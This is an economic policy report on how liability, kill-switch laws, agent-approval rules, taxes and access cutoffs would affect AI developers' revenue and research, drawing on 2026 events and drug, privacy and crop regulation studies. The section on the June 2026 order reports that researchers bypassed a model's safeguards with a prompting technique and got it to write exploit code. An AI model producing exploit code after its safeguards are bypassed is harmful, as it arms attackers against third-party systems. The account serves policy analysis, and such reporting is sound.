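Liability law leaves developers free to sell but lets people who are harmed sue for compensation. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an agent breaking into an unrelated company's computer system. Supporters of this approach generally want whoever profits from a risky product to pay for the damage, and expect this to make developers more careful.

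Liability works much like a tax that is higher for riskier uses. Damages and insurance reduce the developer's profit, but its revenue falls only if it raises prices or turns customers away. According to Anthropic's filing, customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A developer that could be sued for what those customers did would have good reason to enforce its terms more strictly. Some of the customers would start obeying the terms and keep paying, so perfect enforcement of the current terms would reduce revenue by less than 5% to 7%. The loss could be larger if liability also led Anthropic to write stricter terms.

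Lorica raises two practical difficulties. When an AI product causes harm, a court has to separate the model's faults from the mistakes of the company that deployed it. Insurers also have little history to price the risk from, so he is unsure how a market for compulsory insurance would work. If insurers refused to cover some uses at any price, liability could close those markets without a formal ban. Sacra notes the prospectus's warning that claims from a catastrophe could exceed Anthropic's insurance. One judgment of that size could take more money from research than years of lost sales.

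### Limits on agents

A law can forbid agents from doing certain things, such as spending money, require a person to approve each action, or require developers to be able to stop their agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, takes the last approach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu's stated aim is to prevent catastrophic harm.

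This bill would cost developers very little in a normal year, since customers don't stop buying a product just because its maker can switch it off. An order to switch off a model would stop all sales of it for as long as the order lasted, much like the government's order against Anthropic in June 2026.

Europe already has a milder limit on automation. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has limited when companies can leave decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, entirely to software. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. A bank can comply by having an employee make the final decision, and still pay an AI developer for the analysis.

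A stricter rule requiring human approval for most agent actions could apply to most of Anthropic's business. The company's prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, describes the developer platform as an "agentic development environment", Claude Code as a coding agent and Cowork as an agent for office work. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so legislators would now struggle to write a rule that covered agents but not the chatbot.

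Most of the loss would come from customers using agents less, because most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage. An agent fixing a bug may call the model many times as it reads files, makes changes and runs tests, and the customer pays for each call. If a programmer can supervise four agents when they work alone but only two when she has to approve every change, Anthropic would earn half as much from her. If 60% of revenue came from work like this and half of it survived, Anthropic would lose 30% of its revenue. The 60% and the half are both guesses, but any plausible guess for therapy or marketing would give a much smaller loss.

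Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can see whether an agent has paid a bill, but they can't easily tell whether a programmer read an agent's code changes before approving them. People who approve hundreds of actions a day may soon approve them without looking, which would let sales recover.

### Taxes on use

Governments can tax AI as a percentage of its price or as a fixed amount per token. People in the EU already pay value added tax on AI subscriptions, at standard rates of 17% to 27%. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and the tax hardly affects them because they can usually reclaim it.

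Proposals for a special tax on AI usually aim to share its profits or help people who lose their jobs. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% of AI revenue because he expected AI to eliminate many entry-level office jobs. Three percent of Anthropic's third-quarter sales would be about $510 million. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its total sales still rose by $5.4 billion. A tax of that size would not have stopped Anthropic from growing.

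The revenue lost to a higher tax would depend on whether the developer passed it on to customers. If the developer adds a 10% tax to its prices, customers buy less, and its revenue falls by about 5% if they are fairly insensitive to price (an elasticity of −0.5) or 13% if they are quite sensitive (−1.5). If it lowers its own price so that customers pay the same as before, its revenue falls by about 9%. Technical progress would soon offset the price increase, however. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than the previous Opus model, so even with a 10% tax the task would cost 34% less than before. To keep holding sales down, a government would have to keep raising the rate.

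A fixed tax per token raises the price of expensive models by a smaller percentage. Sacra lists prices per million output tokens of $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, the most capable of the three. A tax of $1 per million tokens would raise these prices by 10%, 5% and 2%. This would make the most capable model cheaper relative to the others, which someone worried about capabilities would not want. Calero also objects that a flat tax falls as heavily on uses that help workers as on those that replace them. His own tax, which rises with capability, would avoid the first problem and is meant to reduce the second.

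### Where the lost sales would go

A developer can most easily recover lost sales by selling to other customers, such as those already waiting for capacity. Even if nobody is waiting, a hospital barred from using AI for diagnosis can still buy it for billing. Developers would probably recover a large share of lost sales under a narrow ban, because customers would always have other permitted uses, and a smaller share under a limit on agents in general.

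Customers can also change supplier. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes AI software for lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Anthropic lost that revenue but frontier developers as a group did not, so for the purpose of slowing AI overall, the sale counts as recovered.

Buyers could also leave the frontier developers for an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American firms such as Fireworks run it for customers on US servers. Cursor built a coding model on an earlier Kimi. A buyer who left Claude because of a new rule could get much of the same work done with such a model, and the money would go mostly to the firm that runs it. If the buyer paid Moonshot directly, the rule would help finance a foreign competitor's next training run.

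So far, businesses have been less keen on open models than their low prices would suggest. According to Menlo, the open-source share of the business market for language models fell from 19% to 11% in 2025, when Meta's Llama, the most popular open model, had no major update after April. Those figures predate Kimi K3 and come from a time when businesses were free to choose the best model. A rule that applied only to the large American developers would give businesses a new reason to switch to open models.

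Foreign sellers are a problem mainly for rules that apply to the developer. If Congress delays a release by American companies, a Chinese developer can sell its newest model in Asia or Europe in the meantime. A rule that applies to the user is harder to escape, because an Illinois therapist who uses AI in a prohibited way breaks the law whichever country the software comes from.

### How soon growth would replace the loss

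A company whose revenue grew 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, would recover quickly from even a large loss of revenue. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the earlier figure of 45% from preliminary results. The table shows how long revenue growing at 47% a quarter would take to return to its old level after each of four hypothetical restrictions. The last column uses a slower rate of 50% a year.

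| Hypothetical restriction | Revenue exposed | Share recovered | Net loss | Time to regrow at 47% a quarter | Time to regrow at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in customer service | 2% | 50% | 1% | 2 days | 9 days |
| Ban in several large professions | 10% | 50% | 5% | 12 days | 46 days |
| Human approval for most agent actions | 60% | 50% | 30% | 2.8 months | 10.6 months |
| Restrictions on nearly all uses | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5.4 months | 20.5 months |

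A developer would make up the 5% loss in under two weeks of growth, and the loss of half its revenue in between five and six months. Using a quarterly growth rate of 45% instead of 47% changes these times by less than a day and about a week, respectively. If revenue grows by 50% a year, the same losses take nearly four times as long to make up, so a restriction would have more effect on a developer whose growth had already slowed.

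These times assume that the rule removes some sales once and that the rest grow as fast as before. A rule that closes markets a developer was about to enter would also slow its growth. If Anthropic's growth fell from 47% to 40% a quarter, its revenue after a year would be 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening for as long as the difference in growth lasted.

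## What happened when access to AI models was cut off?

The restrictions in the table above are hypothetical, but governments have cut off access to AI models several times, and developers have sometimes held models back. Such an event can serve as a natural experiment if access changes for reasons unrelated to what a researcher wants to measure. For instance, a regulator who blocks a chatbot over privacy isn't reacting to the developer's sales, so if sales fall soon afterwards, the block probably caused it.

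Most interruptions in access were short, affected one company or one country, and left older products on sale. None took a large market away from every developer for years, which would be the ideal test. These cases are therefore better evidence of how customers and investors react to a shock than of what a lasting restriction would do.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about this, and on Friday evening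 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It kept selling all its other models, as it said that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

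The order came suddenly, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could volunteer their models for vetting before release. A Commerce official later told Congress that the department had not consulted other agencies through a formal review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic did get some warning. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable and that he declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Anthropic argued that older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. On either account, the government was worried about cyberattacks rather than Anthropic's revenue, so the order at least meets the basic condition for a natural experiment.

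On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos again, after what he called significant progress in talks with Anthropic (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 18 full days off sale. More or less in exchange, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Those requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic still gets paid for them, but at a lower price.

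### What it did to Anthropic's sales

The 18 days fell at the end of the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, 144% more than in the first quarter. Growth that fast could hide a considerable loss of revenue from the cutoff.

Anthropic earned an average of $127 million a day in the second quarter and $185 million in the third. If it would normally have earned about $150 million a day in late June, it would have earned $2.7 billion in 18 days. Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus. If customers would have spent a fifth of that $2.7 billion on Fable, and instead bought the same number of Opus tokens at half the price, Anthropic lost about $270 million, less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. If they would have spent half of it on Fable, Anthropic lost about $675 million. Both shares are guesses, and even a fifth seems high for a model that had been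 on sale for three days. The loss would be larger if customers left for OpenAI, and smaller if Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could sell what was freed up to someone else.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but the sales it lost in June because of the order don't explain the slowdown. Those lost sales would have lowered the second-quarter figure, making third-quarter growth look faster. The order could only have slowed later growth by driving customers away for good or making new ones hesitate. That may have happened, but there are plenty of other explanations. Besides the unpopular models and competition from OpenAI, Mowshowitz mentions a possible summer lull and Anthropic's rule that it must keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Anthropic had already conceded on 12 June that this rule had real drawbacks with customers.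 This safety rule may therefore have lost it more Fable sales than the government's order did.

The prospectus doesn't settle the matter. Reuters saw a version before Anthropic published it and described it in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", but that sentence was about its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. About the June order, it warned that something similar could happen again and damage its reputation. Reuters reported no amount for either warning. Anthropic did put a figure on its summer price cuts and discounts. Nolan reports that figure as $600 million, more than twice the first estimate above for the entire suspension.

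At least one customer cared a great deal about Fable in particular. Legion LegalTech, which used the model and has employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order probably affected most of Anthropic's business less, because Claude Code could keep using the Opus and Sonnet models.

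The loss would be hard to measure much better than this, even with Anthropic's daily accounts. Everyone lost Fable at the same time, so there is no comparison group that kept it. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't work either, because if customers switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, the order raised OpenAI's sales, and the gap between the two companies would exaggerate Anthropic's loss.

The June order is also a poor test of whether lost revenue slows research, because it interfered with research directly. Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use the company's best models until the letter of 26 June exempted them, for Mythos only. Anthropic has its models write code and run experiments, so two weeks of restricted access could slow its research more than losing $270 million. There is no obvious sign of lasting delay, though. By the autumn Anthropic was selling newer versions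 of Opus, Sonnet and Fable.

### How investors took it

Anthropic had no public share price in June. The closest substitute was a contract that let people bet on its value before it listed, which fell 3.7% after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. People had bet only $8.6 million on it, so the price may not mean much. But 3.7% of investors' last valuation of Anthropic, $965 billion, is about $36 billion, far more than the company could have lost in sales that month. If the traders were right, almost all the damage came from what the government might do next.

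David Linthicum, an analyst, thought OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries (Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration and opposed the order, speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome it because it could slow AI down (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

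The forecasting company FutureSearch published a detailed forecast for Anthropic before the order and then updated it twice. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) records the changes. FutureSearch's central forecast for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 stayed at an annual rate of $93 billion, but it cut the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic valuation, which it gave a one in ten chance of being too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then rose to about $720 billion once Lutnick lifted the order. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors the government could switch off its best product overnight, and that this would remain true even after the order was lifted.

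The central valuation rose slightly while Fable was offline, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion. FutureSearch attributed the rise to SpaceX, which listed its shares that week and was soon worth more than $2 trillion. So even if Anthropic had been publicly traded, its share price would have reflected both the bad news from Washington and the good news from SpaceX.

Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. It sold its shares above the range it had first suggested, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), 55% more than before the order. The shares rose on the first day of trading. This shows that a developer can lose its best model for 18 days and still raise a record amount of money five months later. The order may still have cost investors money, because revenue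 had grown by almost half in a single quarter and that growth could have outweighed any loss.

The order doesn't seem to have reduced Anthropic's compute purchases either. The published totals for its compute commitments kept rising through the autumn, partly because it was signing new contracts. Amazon, whose researchers had started the affair, remained an investor. At the end of July, Amazon had $15.0 billion left on its financing facility for Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

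All of this happened after the government had backed down, which investors had some reason to expect. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and that three of its advisory opinions on cloud software weighed against doing so. Anthropic also badly wanted a settlement. Semafor reported that the coming share sale added to the pressure on the company, which sent staff to Washington within days. A developer that can end a restriction by improving a safeguard will try hardest to do so when the restriction is most expensive, so costly restrictions of this type may tend to be short.

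### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Unlike the Fable order, the 2023 block on ChatGPT in Italy allows a comparison with people who kept their access. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy law and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, refunded people who had bought a subscription in March and stopped charging other subscribers there. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check. Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, remained available throughout.

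David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries (difference-in-differences) to cancel out anything that affected the whole continent. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, suggested that many Italians were looking for ways around the block.

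The 50% figure probably doesn't measure how much ChatGPT helped, because the product was only four months old and few programmers can have relied on it for half of their work. The authors' explanation is that people lost time finding a workaround. Their later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found instead that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

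Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share returns of Italian companies whose work was more or less exposed to generative AI. They found that returns were about 9% lower for the more exposed companies during the ban. This difference also looks too large to come from four weeks without a new chatbot. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep the ban or extend it to other products, or other news may have affected the same industries that month.

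Both groups of researchers studied the people and companies that use AI, and neither measured how much revenue OpenAI lost. Italians could keep using ChatGPT with tools that disguised their location, but OpenAI had stopped billing Italian subscribers, so it could lose revenue even where use continued. That depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since a less scrupulous company might officially block a country but keep charging customers there.

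### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The longest interruption began in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted the right to use any AI model it bought for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When they couldn't agree, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their government work. According to AllMind, a federal court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

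This is the closest case on record to a sector ban. Anthropic lost a category of customer for months, for reasons unrelated to how well its products worked, and its revenue grew by 144% in its first full quarter without them. But the customers were small. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, announced in July 2025, was worth at most $200 million, less than two days of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Contractors may have spent more. Anthropic had also chosen to risk this business over a matter of principle, and it might not have done so with a customer that provided a quarter of its revenue.

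The Pentagon's experience suggests that large customers are slow to leave. In mid-June, more than three months after the designation, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and it had good reason to make its progress sound impressive. It also said it would no longer depend on one supplier, so the money presumably went to other AI companies and the industry as a whole lost little. Anthropic may even have benefited, because Semafor observed that most of its fights with the government had improved its reputation among the engineers it was trying to recruit. If that helped it attract better researchers, it's not clear that losing some sales slowed it down.

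### When developers hold models back

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step, with a wider release to follow within weeks. Its older models stayed on sale. Two months later, OpenAI's revenue was running at three times the level of a year earlier, so any loss was too small to stand out.

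For a few days at the end of June, neither company was selling its newest model to the general public. A longer overlap would have tested whether customers spend less when the leading developers are delayed together, but this one was too short for anyone to learn much.

Anthropic at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. It first put a model of that class on general sale on 9 June, and had to withdraw it three days later. The general public therefore could not buy Anthropic's most capable type of model for almost the whole of the second quarter, and the company more than doubled its revenue by selling weaker ones. Keeping the strongest model back may have helped by making Anthropic's technology sound formidable. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, complained that the company had described its product as a munition and called it a brand. Whatever the reason,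 a rule that only delays the newest models may take a long time to hurt a developer whose older ones are still selling well.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a broader pause, under which Anthropic would stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until its safety and security measures had caught up (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. It moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to projects such as alignment, and kept existing models on sale (Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. He still thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants governments to block the training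 or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without better safety measures (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have decided that a pause of this length would cost little, or that it made another order like June's less likely. They may still mind losing sales, because Anthropic picked the timing and can resume whenever it likes, and a company will generally choose a pause it can afford. Anthropic also delayed training while it held back releases, so if its next model arrives late, nobody will be able to attribute the delay to a shortage of revenue. It slowed down even though it had just raised more money in a public share sale than any company before it.

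## Have limits on sales slowed research in other industries?

The interruptions to AI access were too short to show whether lost sales slow research. Economists have studied longer-lasting changes in other industries, especially pharmaceuticals, where companies also spend heavily on research before they have anything to sell.

### Drugs, vaccines and the size of the market

Drug companies do more research on the kinds of drug that sell well, but this is little evidence that sales drive research, because a good new drug also creates sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying the ageing of the American baby boom generation. As its members moved into middle age, demand shifted from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science.

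Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they then calculated how much changes in population and income alone would have changed each market between 1970 and 2000. When this potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs that US regulators approved rose by about 4%. For drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, the rise was 4% to 6%. Actual sales also grew by about 4% for every 1% of growth in the potential market, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to actual sales, an elasticity of about 1.

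In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three US policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared clinical trials for the six affected diseases with trials for 26 others between 1983 and 1999. Companies had been starting about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease, and the policies added 1.2 or 1.3 a year. The increase began after about a year and lasted until the end of her data. She estimated that each extra dollar of expected annual sales led companies to spend about six cents more a year on research and development.

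*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) found a much weaker response. The study used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, and isolated the part of market growth that came from population, national income and deaths from each type of disease. Its preferred elasticity was 0.23, so a market 10% larger would bring 2.3% more new drugs. On average, it took another $2.5 billion of revenue to bring one more drug to market.

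### Why the estimates differ

Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, reviewed this research and settled on a range of 0.25 to 1.5 for the long-run elasticity with respect to American revenue. The studies differ partly because drug companies earn higher margins in the United States, so a dollar lost there discourages more research than a dollar lost elsewhere. To adjust for this, Filson and colleagues convert Dubois's 0.23 into an American elasticity of between 0.23 and 0.58. Dubois and his co-authors also had to estimate many years of unobserved sales, and errors in those estimates may have pushed their result towards zero.

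When revenue rises, research probably grows faster at first than companies can sustain, because a rush of new projects means more competition later. When Medicare began to cover prescription drugs, early clinical trials rose by 2.4% to 4.7% for each 1% of extra revenue, according to a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood that the review discusses. In one of Filson's own simulations, in which every country abandons price controls, the number of research programmes almost triples and then settles about 50% above its starting level.

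The size of the change also affects the elasticity. Abbott and Vernon simulated drug companies' decisions under price cuts, and the review converts their results into revenue elasticities of about 0.6 for small cuts and 1.4 for large ones. Most projects are still worth doing after a small cut, but none are if the price falls to the cost of production, even though the company still has revenue.

Finkelstein's results don't give a usable elasticity. Hepatitis B vaccination of infants started from almost nothing, so the percentage increase in the market was practically infinite. Filson and colleagues tried a formula that averages the starting and final values, and got 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for flu.

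A more serious problem for anyone hoping to slow a whole technology is that Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories with one another. If a company moves its chemists from acne to arthritis, their method counts this as a strong response to market size even though total research hasn't changed, as they point out. When they no longer controlled for industry-wide changes over time, the elasticity with respect to the potential market fell from about 4 to 0.22 for all non-generic drugs and 0.41 for new active ingredients. Those figures are less reliable, because other things also changed over the thirty years, but they suggest that money moves between diseases much more readily than it enters or leaves drug research.

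Lost revenue also seems to affect the late, expensive stages of research more than the early ones. Finkelstein found no detectable increase in animal trials or patents, although her data on both were poorer. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found that Medicare's drug coverage had no causal effect on the underlying biomedical science over the following decade. Universities and public agencies pay for much of that science. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research, while members of the main drug industry association spent about $40 billion.

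These elasticities relate revenue directly to new drugs, so they already include the diminishing returns to research and any money that investors put in to replace lost sales. In the earlier formula for how much progress slows, they correspond to *b* × (1 − *f*) × *e*, and multiplying them by *e* again would count the diminishing returns twice. Research budgets can respond strongly to revenue even when the elasticity is low. In Dubois's theoretical model, companies enter a market until their revenue only just covers their development costs, so spending falls in line with revenue. The number of drugs falls by less because each one costs less to develop in a smaller market.

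### Rules that raised costs or drove investors away

Ageing and Medicare mostly made markets larger, whereas Europe's data protection law made some businesses more expensive to run and exposed them to large fines. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement began in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS (2021), the journal's publisher. The effect was largest in the first six months.

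Investors had known about the law since April 2016, but most reacted only when enforcement began. This slightly weakens the theory that a bill can deter investors years before it takes effect, although deals with consumer-facing companies did fall earlier.

The 26% figure overstates the worldwide loss if investors moved their money instead of withdrawing it. A deal that moves from Berlin to Boston widens the gap between the EU and the US by two deals but leaves the total unchanged. Some investors probably did move their money, since Jia, Jin and colleagues later found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors had cut back in the EU and turned to companies closer to home. The studies also count deals rather than research, and a company that fails to raise money from one investor may find it elsewhere or do the same research on a smaller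 budget.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* uses patents to measure innovation in French companies. Those with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, so growing from 49 employees to 50 is expensive. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Companies normally patent more when their export markets grow, but those just below 50 employees increase their patenting much less.

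Aghion and colleagues used these patterns and a model of the French economy to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.7%. The percentage fall in innovation is more than twice the fall in profits, a stronger response than in most of the drug studies. This estimate depends on the model, however, and on a rule that penalises growth. An AI law that applied only above a certain revenue or training budget could similarly discourage smaller companies from reaching the frontier, but it would have less effect on companies already far above the threshold.

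The French rules reduced only incremental patents. The number of patents that later inventors cited heavily, or whose text was unusually novel, didn't fall, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants to end up far above it. An earlier comparison between countries by Griffith and Macartney found the opposite: job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Because these findings conflict, they don't reliably predict whether an AI developer would cut its largest training runs first or last.

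### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Among these cases, Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops most resembles a deployment restriction. The EU approved no new crops for sale after October 1998, and in June 1999 several governments agreed to block approvals until stricter rules were in place. Companies and universities could still do research and apply to run field trials.

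Companies applied to run far fewer field trials. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted 61 notifications of new trials in 2001, 76% fewer than in 1998. Companies must complete these long and costly trials before they can ask for approval, and they had little reason to do so if no approval would follow.

The moratorium can't have caused all of the 76% decrease. Many Europeans disliked these crops, and shoppers might have refused them even if the EU had approved them. In a survey for the European Commission, about 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as the main reason for cancelling projects, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Others named public opposition or doubts about the future market. These reasons overlap, since a moratorium makes the future market more doubtful.

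It is harder to tell how much of this research stopped and how much moved abroad. The NZ Herald reported that in the same survey, 61% of private companies and 39% of research institutes and universities said they had cancelled projects. That research stopped in Europe. The institutes and universities cancelled less often, which would make sense if they depended less on future sales.

Meanwhile, field trials were increasing in the United States and in many countries in Asia, Africa and South America. Some European projects may have moved there, particularly since multinational companies ran 65% of Europe's trials and could choose where to work. But American trials might have increased anyway, and the totals don't track individual projects. Menrad predicted at the time that companies would leave if the moratorium continued. There is firmer evidence from a later dispute. After an EU court ruled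 that genome-edited plants were subject to the same rules, the largest trader in seed potatoes, a Dutch company, announced that it would move its gene-editing research out of the EU, according to European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research*.

Some work continued in European laboratories, where 11% of projects involved plants that produce medicines. But Europe had only 16 field trials of such plants in eleven years, while the United States had 315 over a similar period. The moratorium explains only part of that difference, because it covered only the last few years. Still, the pattern resembles the one in vaccines, where early research responded less to the market than late development did.

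It made little difference to Europe whether a project was cancelled or moved to Iowa, but only the cancelled projects matter to people who want to slow a technology everywhere, and we can't tell from the evidence how many there were. Researchers also didn't expect the drop to last. The German institute that ran the survey predicted another surge in trials once new EU rules were in place.

### When regulation encourages innovation

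Finkelstein's vaccine study is also the best evidence that regulation can stimulate research, because she could compare the affected diseases with others that relied on similar technology. But trials rose clearly for only two of the four vaccines that the liability fund covered. She concluded that the extra research was socially wasteful for most of the diseases, because companies were mainly competing for one another's customers. An AI approval scheme that raised sales, or a law that limited developers' liability, could likewise increase research spending.

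Rules that only impose costs can occasionally have the same effect. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, whose work Aghion and colleagues cite, found more innovation in American states that had made it harder to fire people. They argue that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to dismiss them afterwards. Other economists who studied the same laws found that employment and productivity fell, so this is weaker support than the vaccine trials.

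Such limits more often redirect research than stimulate it. The French rules shifted patents towards labour-saving machines, as one would expect if hiring becomes more expensive. Energy prices had a similar effect on air conditioners. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model on sale at the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy had become more expensive, efficiency improved greatly and costs changed little. If a law required human approval for each action an AI agent takes, developers might work on agents that accomplish more per approval, and those could be more capable.

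### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug treats a few diseases, but programmers, lawyers and hospitals can all use the same frontier model. If a government banned AI from legal work, developers would have less reason to build legal products but nearly as much reason to train a better general model. The large elasticities for single drug categories are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a ban in one profession. They are more relevant to a restriction on most uses of AI, which would shrink the market for the model itself and might lead investors to switch to another technology.

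Research also pays back much sooner in AI. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from first research to approval, and a modified crop takes 8 to 12 years to go on sale. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in less than half a year. AI developers could in principle adjust their research within months, as vaccine makers did when they had candidates ready to test, but the developers' compute commitments will keep some of their research spending fixed for years. Drug companies also tend to finish projects they have started. In Filson's model, only an extreme fall in expected revenue makes a company abandon a drug already in clinical development, because it has already paid for the early research and the remaining work is still worthwhile.

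The location of research matters less for AI than for crops. A company had to test a modified maize plant under European conditions to sell it in Europe, so closing the European market made European trials pointless. An AI developer can train a model in Texas and sell it almost anywhere. A European ban would remove Europe's share of the revenue, but the training run would still pay off in other markets. Developers would also have little reason to move their laboratories, because a deployment restriction leaves research legal where it is.

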